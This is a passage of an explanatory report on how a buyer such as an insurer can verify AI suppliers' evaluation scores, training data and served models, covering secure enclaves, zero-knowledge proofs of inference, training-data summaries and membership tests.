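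Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious operator read an AMD enclave's memory or forge its reports. *SKYFALL* describes another way for an operator to extract data from AMD enclaves.

The connection to the enclave can also be insecure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that a client can check a genuine enclave and still send its data to a compromised machine. The flaw affected Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. An internet standards group is adding formal verification (mathematical checks of a protocol's design) to its work on the problem. Before uploading any questions, an evaluator should ask whether the software it uses has the same flaw.

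The chip makers have mostly followed the usual routine for security flaws. De Meulemeester and colleagues coordinated their disclosure with Intel and AMD, and AMD gave the SKYFALL flaw a vulnerability number, which helps customers track it. When a maker can fix a flaw with an update, enclaves have an advantage over most computers because their signed report includes the version of the chip's internal software. An evaluator can therefore refuse to send anything to a machine that hasn't installed the fix. A weakness that depends on physical access may be harder to fix with an update and could last until customers replace the hardware.

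For the insurer, the danger depends largely on who owns the data centre. A stranger would have trouble getting to a server in a large cloud provider's data centre, but a supplier that runs enclaves in its own has physical access at any time and a reason to forge a good score. The insurer should prefer a test on machines that belong to neither the supplier nor the evaluator. It should also ask when the test took place and on which chip, because a signature from 2025 will still pass the mathematical check after researchers have shown how to forge one on that kind of chip.

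## How can a cryptographic proof back an evaluation result?

To make a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier runs the model on any computer and produces a file that it could not feasibly have made unless the committed weights gave the stated answer. The buyer checks the file by calculation and learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. Unlike a score from a secure enclave, the proof doesn't depend on a chip maker's signature.

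### A model with two weights

Suppose a supplier's model has just two weights, *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 4, and turns an input *x* into an output

*y* = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂

Suppliers usually commit to weights with a hash, but proving something about a hash takes thousands of steps. This example uses another kind of commitment, made from powers of 2 and 3, which lets the buyer do arithmetic on numbers it can't see. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

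The supplier picks two random numbers, 5 and 7, to disguise the weights. It then publishes two values, with the weights as powers of 2 and the random numbers as powers of 3:

*C*₁ = 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, remainder 12

*C*₂ = 2⁴ × 3⁷ = 34,992, remainder 9

The buyer sends *x* = 2. The supplier returns the output, 3 × 2 + 4 = 10, and does the same sum with the random numbers, *s* = 5 × 2 + 7 = 17. The number 17 is the proof. The buyer checks it by comparing 2ʸ × 3ˢ with *C*₁ˣ × *C*₂:

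2¹⁰ × 3¹⁷ leaves remainder 8

12² × 9 = 1,296 leaves remainder 8

The two sides agree because squaring *C*₁ doubles the hidden powers and multiplying by *C*₂ adds the other pair. The buyer has therefore computed 2 to the power *w*₁*x* + *w*₂ without seeing either weight. If the supplier had claimed an output of 11, the first remainder would have been 16.

The buyer can't work out the weights from this exchange, because a supplier with weights 1 and 8 and random numbers 8 and 1 would have sent the same 12, 9, 10 and 17. With numbers this small, a dishonest supplier could later claim that its weights had been 1 and 8. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows how to find a second set that fits.

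The proof doesn't hide what the outputs reveal about the weights. If the buyer queries the model again with *x* = 3 and gets 13, it has two equations and can solve for both weights. A large model's outputs would reveal its weights far more slowly.

Running a language model involves many multiplications and additions, along with steps such as comparing two numbers. The supplier writes the whole computation as a list of equations, called a circuit, and proves that it knows secret numbers satisfying all of them. Checking the proof takes much less computation than rerunning the model because the proof system combines the equations into polynomials and tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and there are 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false claim has about a 5 in 10³² chance of passing. The supplier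 must not be able to choose the point, so most systems derive it from a hash of everything the supplier has already committed to.

### Setup, Prove and Verify

South and colleagues built their evaluation system on ezkl, a toolkit that converts a model in a common file format into a circuit. Their system uses two operations to create keys and proofs:

Setup(1^λ, *W*, *f*) → (*pk*, *vk*)

Prove(*pk*, *W*, *x*, *y*) → π, which contains *H*(*W*) and *y*

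The third operation is the check, which has the general form Verify(*vk*, *x*, π) in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

| Operation | Who runs it | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Supplier, once per model | Security level λ, weights *W*, architecture *f* | A large proving key *pk* and a small verification key *vk* |
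| Prove | Supplier, once per answer | *pk*, *W*, question *x*, answer *y* | The proof π |
| Verify | Anyone | *vk*, *x*, π | Accept or reject |

To prove a score on 500 questions, the supplier runs Prove 500 times. Every proof contains the weight hash, so the buyer can check that the same weights answered every question. The supplier can't send the hard questions to a better model without the buyer noticing. It also can't hide the questions it got wrong by leaving them out, as long as the buyer knows how many questions there were.

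The proofs rely on public parameters generated from secret random numbers, known as "toxic waste". Anyone who knew these numbers could forge proofs. South and colleagues take their parameters from a public ceremony in which many people each contribute randomness. The parameters are safe if at least one contributor deleted their share.

### Turning 500 proofs into one score

South and colleagues describe three ways to package the proofs.

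| Package | What the buyer can see | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| All the proofs in one bundle | Every answer, from which it can compute any score | Almost none |
| One proof that all the others are valid | Every answer | A large extra circuit |
| One proof that also marks the answers | Only the score | A custom circuit, and somebody to check the marking code |

The plain bundle is the most useful to a buyer. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results on white and male faces. A buyer could discover this from the bundle but not from the score alone. An insurer could use the bundle to check whether the model's mistakes fall mainly on one group of claimants. However, the supplier must disclose all its test answers. Size isn't an obstacle for small models. The bundle for a handwritten digit classifier took up less than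 100 megabytes.

A single proof that still lists every answer makes sense on a blockchain, where storage is expensive, but does little for an evaluation.

In the basic design, the questions are public too, so they can't include real claim files. The supplier could keep the questions private and include a hash of the test set in the proof. South and colleagues acknowledge that readers who don't know the questions can learn nothing from the score alone. But an insurer that wrote the questions could compute the hash and confirm that the score came from its own test.

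### Predict, then prove

A proof takes much longer to produce than an answer, so South and colleagues describe an approach they call "predict, then prove". The supplier can answer at once and record the question, the answer and the weight hash, which takes almost no extra work. It can prove the answer minutes or months later, for every request or only for those that a customer challenges.

This suits regulated work such as insurance. If a claimant disputes a refused claim two years later, the insurer could ask for a proof then, provided the supplier has kept the weights and the proving key.

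South and colleagues note that a late proof shows that the supplier has weights that produce the answer, but not that it used them at the time. Suppose the supplier ran a cheaper model, which recommended paying a claim. When the insurer asks for a proof, the supplier runs the advertised model, gets the same recommendation and proves that. Two models will often agree on a one-word recommendation but will rarely write the same 200-word letter, so a late proof is more convincing for long answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) observes that recomputing an answer takes at least as much work as computing it honestly, so the supplier saves nothing by substituting a cheaper model if it has to prove every answer.

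For an evaluation the difference hardly matters, because the buyer only wants to know what the committed weights can do.

### What South and colleagues measured

They tested the system on models from a simple regression to nanoGPT, a small language model designed to replicate GPT-2. Here are some of their results for a single answer:

| Model | Weights | Proving | Checking | Proof | Proving key |
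|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
| Image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older kind of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

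An insurer that uses a small classifier to flag suspicious claims could use this system to prove every decision. Proofs for language models were much slower, with nanoGPT taking 46 minutes per token. South and colleagues found that model size was limited mainly by the memory needed to hold the proving key.

The number of weights is a poor guide to proving time. nanoGPT has about a quarter as many weights as the image generator but took 20 times as long to prove, largely because it uses each weight in more operations. South and colleagues say that proving time grows roughly in line with the number of equations, rounded up to a power of two. By that rule, nanoGPT, which has the most equations of the models they tested, should have taken only eight times as long.

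### From 250,000 weights to 400 billion

If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the nanoGPT result would imply nearly three years per token for a model with 8 billion weights. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. Measured times have since been shorter than both estimates.

Two systems from 2026 are well ahead of the earlier ones. FlashProve comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a supplier to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The other system is by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, who compares both with zkLLM, a system from 2024:

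| System | Weights | Text proved in one run | Graphics chip | Time | Per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | 0.39 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 s | 0.009 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.023 s | No |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.024 s | No |

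FlashProve's model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is the largest in any of these measurements. It is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a small part of the network, and the prover has to handle only that part. Sable's is the largest of the models that use all their weights for every token.

The last column matters to a supplier with secret weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights. A supplier issuing a proof for each of an insurer's 100,000 claims a year would reach that number in about ten weeks. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public, while FlashProve also suits models with secret weights.

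FlashProve's speed per token counts every token the model processes, including those in the claim file, but by default each proof checks only the single token that follows the text. An insurer that wanted a one-word recommendation on each of its 500 old claims would need 500 proofs. Generating them on one H100 would take about 78 minutes, plus a one-off 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Checking them would take longer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a checking time of 17 seconds and a size of 18.78 megabytes per proof, so the insurer would have to download over 9 gigabytes and run a 24-thread computer for nearly two and a half hours. That is still manageable for a yearly test. The 1,024-token limit is a bigger problem, because it allows only roughly 750 words and many claim files are longer.

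Proofs for everyday use cost more. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Solberg puts Sable's overhead at about 90 times that of a fast commercial-style setup. The price in dollars is less alarming, at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or $6,400 a year for 100,000 claims. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that such proofs would also help a developer detect insiders tampering with its models, so some suppliers may be willing to pay part of the cost.

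Forecasts of proving time still deserve caution, even from the people building the systems. Solberg modelled the proving time in detail and predicted 38 seconds for the proof that took 92.5. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's public weights rather than on Claude, and nobody seems to have published a proved evaluation score for a closed commercial model. The start-up Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token limit in August 2026, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, but labelled its benchmarks as alpha results.

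The survey by Peng and colleagues covers work only up to August 2025, so it omits these newer systems. A buyer who has read that proofs are impractical for large models should check the date of the source.

### Rounding

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that commercial models give different answers to the same prompt even when they always pick the most likely token.

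FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a whole-number version and prove that version, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. Sable's version picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. It scored 81.8% on a multiple-choice knowledge test (the original scored 83.2%) and 88.0% on school mathematics problems (the original scored 88.6%). FlashProve's version differed from its original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

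These losses are small in an average score, but they can change individual answers. If two versions disagreed independently on 6.8% of tokens, they would write the same 50-token reply only about 3% of the time. Real replies are usually more predictable than encyclopedia text, so the true share of identical replies is probably higher. Even so, if a supplier proves the score of the whole-number version but serves the floating-point one, the proof doesn't cover the model the insurer is using.

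The supplier could serve the whole-number version instead. Solberg's software for this generated text as fast as a common compressed version for a single user, and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 users at once. More precision would recover some of the lost accuracy, but Solberg estimates that the most promising change would add 30% to 68% to the proving time.

Song instead leaves the served model unchanged. The supplier records the model's floating-point computation, and the proof shows that randomly chosen steps were correct to within a rounding tolerance. Under the default settings, a supplier could fake just under half of the computation and still pass. This is enough to catch a supplier that swaps the whole model, but it is a loose standard for a test score. Song's main measured result also used a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, and took 450 seconds.

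### Random choices and long replies

Language models often choose between likely words at random. If the supplier controls the random numbers, it can rerun a question until the model gets it right and provide a proof for only that attempt. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time has a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in three attempts.

The remedy is to fix the random numbers in advance. Sable derives them from a value the buyer supplies, and its proof covers each random choice. Solberg found that this barely increased the proof's time or size. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, so an evaluator using it would have to make the model always pick its most likely word.

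Long replies used to be slow to prove because each new token needed its own proof. South and colleagues partly avoided the delay by generating the whole text first and then proving the tokens in parallel. Sable covers an entire reply in one proof, including the point where the model stopped. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token, but its rule is looser than requiring each token to be the most likely one. A reply that the supplier has cut short still passes this check.

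Proving many tokens together also takes less time per token. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that, for GPT-2, a text eight times as long took only about 1.8 times as long to prove, but its texts had at most 32 tokens. Solberg found that at 16,384 tokens, comparing every token with the ones before it made up about half of the work.

An insurer should ask which of these a supplier's proof covers, particularly if the model reasons at length before it answers. A proof of the last token would confirm that the model produced the recommendation from the reasoning text, but not that the model wrote that text.

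### What the proof gives away about the design

South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs reveal the general type of model, because the circuit follows its structure. They could hide details such as the number of layers, but the proofs would be larger. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a layer separately, and each proof is 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes however wide the layer is. The size of a proof therefore doesn't reveal the layer's width, but the number of proofs might still reveal how many layers there are. Song aims to hide the model's depth, its width and whether it uses a mixture of experts, but hasn't yet made different architectures indistinguishable.

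Under Annex XII of the AI Act, a business that builds on a model in the European Union should get the model's architecture and number of weights even without a proof. The supplier worries that a public proof would also reveal these details to its competitors.

Buyers also have a reason to want the structure disclosed. If nobody outside the supplier can see the circuit, the supplier could build one that contains a list of the correct test answers and looks them up. All the proofs would be valid and the score would be perfect, so someone independent has to confirm that the circuit describes an ordinary language model.

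### Scores that need a judge

Multiple-choice results are the easiest to prove, because marking an answer only requires comparing it with the correct letter. South and colleagues also consider HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short programs and the marker runs them. Anyone can run the programs if the supplier publishes them, but to keep them secret, the supplier has to prove that it joined the tokens in the right order and that each program ran and gave the stated result, which is much harder.

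Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the model's refusal letters are clear and polite. If another AI model marks the letters, that model needs its own commitment and proofs, unless its weights are public and it always gives the same letter the same mark. If the insurer's staff mark them, no proof can show that their marks were fair. A proof could still establish that the letters came from the committed weights. The supplier could then publish the letters so other people can mark them and compare the results.

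### Mathematics in place of a chip maker

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a hardware vendor, but they add more overhead than enclaves do, and for large language models that overhead is high. Peng and colleagues rate the overhead as moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs and low for enclaves.

In return, the insurer no longer has to care where the computation ran, because physical access to the machine doesn't help a supplier forge a proof. FlashProve and Sable also rely on hash functions, so they don't need a ceremony like the one that produced South and colleagues' parameters.

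The insurer has to trust the circuit instead, and small mistakes in a circuit can be serious. The two-weight example contains such a mistake. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when both sides keep only remainders after division by 23, so an output of 21 would have passed the check just as 10 did. A proper circuit would also require the output to be less than 11. Solberg had to handle the same problem on a larger scale, because Sable keeps remainders after division by a number just over 2 billion. In one test, a forged proof changed every token a small model had generated. The finished system rejects the forgery, but would have accepted it if the limit on one equation had been slightly looser.

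FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that their protocol is sound and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow reference version of the checking program in Lean, and it agreed with the fast version on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match. People have to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs hasn't been formally checked. This should worry suppliers more than buyers, because a mistake there might leak the weights but can't make a correct checking program accept a false answer.

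An enclave still has one clear advantage over a proof, since it can keep the test questions secret from the supplier. With a proof, the supplier has to read every question to answer it. The evaluator can prevent cheating on the first test by sending the questions only after the supplier has published the weight hash, when it is too late to train the tested weights on them. The supplier could still train its next model on those questions, so the evaluator needs new ones for each test. An insurer can manage this more easily than most evaluators because its staff settle new motor claims every week.

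## What can a supplier prove about its training data?

A proof that a set of weights scored 90% doesn't show what the supplier trained them on. If the insurer's claim files went into the training data, another customer could conceivably get a claimant's details out of the model. If the supplier used copyrighted works or personal data unlawfully, a court could order changes to a model that the insurer depends on. If the test questions were in the training data, the 90% score may be the result of memorized answers.

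### What the public summary discloses

Since August 2025, suppliers of new general-purpose models in the European Union have had to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013 also requires high-level summaries, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

The EU form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A supplier ticks one of three very broad size ranges for each type of content. It names any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for that type. It also lists the 10% of crawled websites that supplied the most content, though smaller companies can list fewer. For licensed data, it only has to state whether it has licences and what types of content they cover.

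Here are the main entries in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

| Source | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| All text | More than 10 trillion tokens | The share from each source |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages | Which editions of the archive |
| Websites crawled | Categories, such as patent repositories and community sites | The websites' names |
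| Private data from partners | Text, images, video and audio | The partners' names |
| Users | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | How much data |
| Other AI models | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, and specialised internal and third-party models | The specialised models' names |

OpenAI didn't have to disclose everything in the last column. The Commission doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources, and suppliers have to name private datasets only if they are already publicly known. The missing website names are harder to excuse because the Commission asks for a list in its form, though OpenAI could point out that the Commission's notice also refers to a "summarised narrative form".

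The insurer learns from this entry that OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT. If one of the insurer's claims handlers pasted a medical report into a personal account, OpenAI might have trained on it. The entry doesn't cover business customers, so the insurer still relies on OpenAI's separate promise not to train on their data by default.

A novelist would learn even less, because the summary gives no way to find out whether the novel was in Common Crawl, a partner's archive or a crawled website. The crawling dates don't help much either. OpenAI gives a start date of about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so the dates may refer to the age of some of the material rather than when its crawler collected it. The form has no question about benchmarks.

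The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. In late 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab thought should have one but for which it found none. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's recent models mostly got a C and a D+. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no supplier had named the websites it crawled.

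A summary can comply with the law and still get a low grade. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the lab scores up to 242 items and treats optional ones as compulsory, to reward suppliers that disclose more than the law requires. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, earned an A and an A+, so a detailed summary is possible, though it is probably easier for a project that releases its models openly than for a company with competitors.

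The larger problem is that a detailed summary can still be wrong. The EU's AI Office can check whether a supplier has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the training data. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that rights holders still have to prove in court that a supplier used their content.

The Commission recommends that suppliers tell rights holders, on request, whether they trained on content from a particular website. Compliance is voluntary, but the insurer need only send an email to ask about its own site.

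### Re-running parts of the training

A supplier could let somebody check its training records instead. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a way to do this without repeating the whole training run:

1. The supplier hashes every training text, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. It joins the hashes end to end, adds a random number *r*, and hashes the result to get a seed: *s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*).
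2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the texts.
3. During training, the supplier regularly saves a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint.
4. The supplier gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment between two checkpoints. It then retrains a few segments and compares the resulting weights with the supplier's next checkpoint, allowing for small differences between machines.

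The seed makes it hard to invent a false training history, because changing one character of one text changes the starting weights and the order of all the texts, so the invented history no longer leads to the finished model. Without the seed, a supplier that had trained on pirated books could choose starting weights close to those of the finished model, or make up texts that moved the weights toward them.

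The cheap tests rely on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. If the loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, the advantage for a text *d* at checkpoint *W* is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on *d*

*M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model saw *d*, then gradually fade. If *M* fails to jump for many of the texts in a segment, the supplier probably didn't train on them when it claims it did. Testing 1% of the texts this way adds about 1.3% to the cost of training.

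Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and divided the run into 18 segments. Their tests exposed a training history made by joining two runs and another with invented checkpoints. The tests could also detect when the supplier had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's texts. The fading advantage also appeared in other models with up to a billion weights.

Secret additions are harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. Retraining a segment reveals them, since the weights come out different, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. Retraining two of the 18 at random would take about 11% of the original run's compute and have an 11% chance of including a single altered segment. Large additions also cause a suspicious jump in the weights, which the verifier can use to choose a segment. But the smallest addition in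 the experiments was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, roughly the length of 190 novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations, and it would be just as likely to miss a few thousand of the insurer's claim files.

The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the training, and it has to see the data and weights, which suppliers don't want to disclose. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust. Their method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows the data in advance. Suppliers now commonly use reinforcement learning in the last stage of training, so a check of a current model would miss that stage.

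### Proving the training without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to show the data to anyone. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the supplier first publishes a hash of every training example. The supplier proves that it calculated the change to the weights correctly for each batch of examples, then publishes a hash of the finished weights. Anyone can then propose a question about the data or the model, such as whether any training image closely resembles a photographer's picture. The supplier computes the answer and proves that it used the data and weights it hashed.

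The system works on small models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 26 and 328 seconds, and checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. A copyright check on 1,020 pictures of flowers cost $108, or about 10 cents per picture. That apparently excludes the cost of proving the training, which started at $282 for a model within 1% of normal accuracy.

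A supplier could afford these prices for a small classifier that flags suspicious claims, but not for a large language model. GPT-6 Astra's training text is more than 10 trillion tokens, equivalent to at least 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. At 10 cents per document, a single copyright check of the whole set would cost at least a billion dollars. This estimate is crude because text and pictures need different checks, but the price would still have to fall enormously.

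Proving the training would be harder still. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training takes much longer than answering a question, often involves randomness, and has stages that each depend on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an older image classifier. Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 took 18,000 steps to train. Even if each step took only 15 minutes to prove, the whole proof would take about six months.

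Proofs of a model's answers have become much faster since 2024, but proofs of language model training don't seem to have sped up comparably. Liang and colleagues call their October 2026 system a "proof of training", which a buyer could easily misunderstand because the proof doesn't cover how the supplier arrived at the weights. The supplier commits to its finished weights, an auditor picks some texts, and the supplier proves how well the model predicts them.

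Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by leaving out the training history. They measured times for the main building blocks of the calculation: 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times don't cover a complete proof of a whole model.

### Why it is harder to prove that a text was absent

With a committed dataset and a proof of training, a supplier can show that it used a text by revealing the text and its place in the list of hashes. To show that it didn't use a text, it has to account for everything that went into the model.

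Waiwitlikhit and colleagues allow training to start from a public model that someone else has trained, in which case the proof covers only the data the supplier added. If the earlier model had learned from a pirated novel, the supplier could still prove that the novel wasn't in its own dataset.

Synthetic data, meaning text that other AI models wrote, causes a similar problem. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra isn't a modified version of an earlier model, but the company did train it on text from at least three earlier models. Suppose GPT-5.5 had been trained on the novel and then written a plot summary that went into GPT-6 Astra's training data. A search of that data for the novel's sentences would find nothing. To rule out any influence from the novel, OpenAI would need a proof for GPT-5.5 too, and for every model that wrote training data for GPT-5.5. For the third-party models it used, OpenAI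 would need proofs from their suppliers.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as the same text. If a supplier changes one comma, the hash no longer matches. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original, while a text that was never in the training data may overlap heavily with one that was. In the insurer's claim files, a supplier might replace the claimants' names but keep their injuries, and two unrelated letters about a dented bumper may share most of their sentences.

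Even researchers with the complete training data have to decide how much of a text can appear in it before the text no longer counts as absent. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) counted a text as absent if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. An earlier benchmark allowed up to 80%. A supplier that proved a text "absent" under the looser rule might have trained on most of it, so the insurer should ask which rule the proof uses.

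Finally, a proof about the data doesn't show how the supplier obtained it. A novel has the same hash whether the supplier licensed it or downloaded it from a pirate site, and a medical report contains no evidence that the patient agreed to its use. The Commission leaves lawful collection to other laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. Licensing is easier to prove. Publishers could sign the hashes of the works they license, and the supplier could then prove that every novel in its dataset had a publisher's signature, but most web pages have nobody who could sign for them.

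If the insurer writes its test questions after the supplier has committed to the weights, it doesn't need proof that the questions were absent from the training data. This approach doesn't work for a published benchmark, because its questions have already been written.

### How reliable are membership tests?

Without the supplier's cooperation, an outsider can only look for traces of a text in the model's behaviour. A membership test estimates whether a text was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. Most of these tests need the probability the model assigns to each token, which an ordinary customer may not be able to see.

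Researchers score the tests by AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training text than to a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Shi and colleagues tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, whose developers have published all the training data. The best tests averaged an AUC of only 0.68. If the scores for used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with that AUC would detect only about 16% of used texts when set to falsely flag 5% of unused ones. Such a test is far too weak to accuse a supplier of using one particular claim file.

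Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got even worse results in *CheckMIABench*. They took models partway through training and compared texts the models had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled order. On models of up to 2.8 billion weights, none of the six tests could tell the two groups apart significantly better than guessing. The paper mentions that other researchers succeeded with a stronger method, but that method requires training many additional models for comparison, which is extremely expensive.

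Earlier studies had reported much better results, partly because their comparisons were unfair. One well-known benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unused ones. Other researchers showed that a simple program could tell the two groups apart by their words, without access to any model. It correctly identified 94.7% of the training texts while falsely flagging 5% of the others. A high score on such a benchmark may only mean that the test can tell old articles from new ones. Shi and colleagues found that the AUC of some tests shifted by as much as 0.42 when the two groups of texts differed.

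The tests are more useful for benchmark questions. One of the best had an average AUC of 0.59 on text from the first stage of training (mostly web pages, academic papers and code) and 0.78 on text from the middle stage. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to curated mathematics such as GSM8K, a set of school problems that is also a popular benchmark. A buyer with access to the probabilities could therefore get a reasonable hint that a model had seen a mathematics benchmark, but these results don't show that the same would hold for insurance questions.

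Unlike most outsiders, the insurer knows which files it sent to the supplier. It could pick 1,000 claims at random to send and hold back another 1,000. When the supplier releases its next model, the insurer could compare the model's predictions for the two groups. Random selection would make the groups alike, so a difference between their averages would be good evidence that the supplier had trained on the files. Even an AUC of 0.59 would be enough, since the averages would then differ by about seven times as much as they typically would by chance.

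If the supplier keeps the probabilities private, it could use a method like Liang and colleagues' to prove how well the model predicts each group. But finding no difference between the groups wouldn't prove that the supplier hadn't trained on the files it received. If the tests perform as badly on its model as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two averages would look the same even if the supplier had trained on every file.

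## How can a buyer check that the served model is the evaluated one?

An evaluator's findings, whether about a model's score or its training data, apply only to the version the evaluator examined, but the insurer sends its claims to whichever version the supplier is running that day.

The served model can differ from the evaluated one for ordinary commercial reasons. A supplier can save money by rounding the weights to fewer digits or by sending some requests to a smaller model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a busy supplier might divert requests to a less loaded version of the same model, which may be well meant but still changes what the buyer gets. A supplier may also update a model without telling anyone.

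The model's behaviour can change even if the weights don't. Suppliers often add system instructions (text the model reads before the user's message), filter inputs and outputs, and set how long the model may reason before it answers.

A dispute over election answers in November 2026 concerned whether the version of Claude that was tested matched the one served to the public. McQue (2026) reported in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may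 not have been active. The non-profit said it had checked Claude's answers from that interface against those on the web and found them comparable.

That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't tell how close the answers were. Even if the missing safeguards made no difference to the election answers, Anthropic's reply matters to the insurer, whose software would also use the developer interface. A good safety score for the chat website might not apply to that software. Anthropic also said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on the website, which doesn't change the hash of the weights. To identify what it is serving, a supplier would have to commit to the instructions, filters and settings as well as the weights.

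### Comparing samples of answers

Without the supplier's help, the insurer can only study the model's answers. Asking the model what it is doesn't work. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family but gave reliable details of their size or how their weights were rounded less than 5% of the time. They also found that a one-line system instruction could usually make a model claim to be another company's.

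Buyers also can't verify a model by checking that its answers are identical to those of a reference copy. Across 100 questions, commercial hosts' answers never exactly matched those from Cai and colleagues' own copies of the same models, even when the models always picked the most likely token. The hosts probably weren't cheating, since differences in software and rounding are enough to cause these mismatches.

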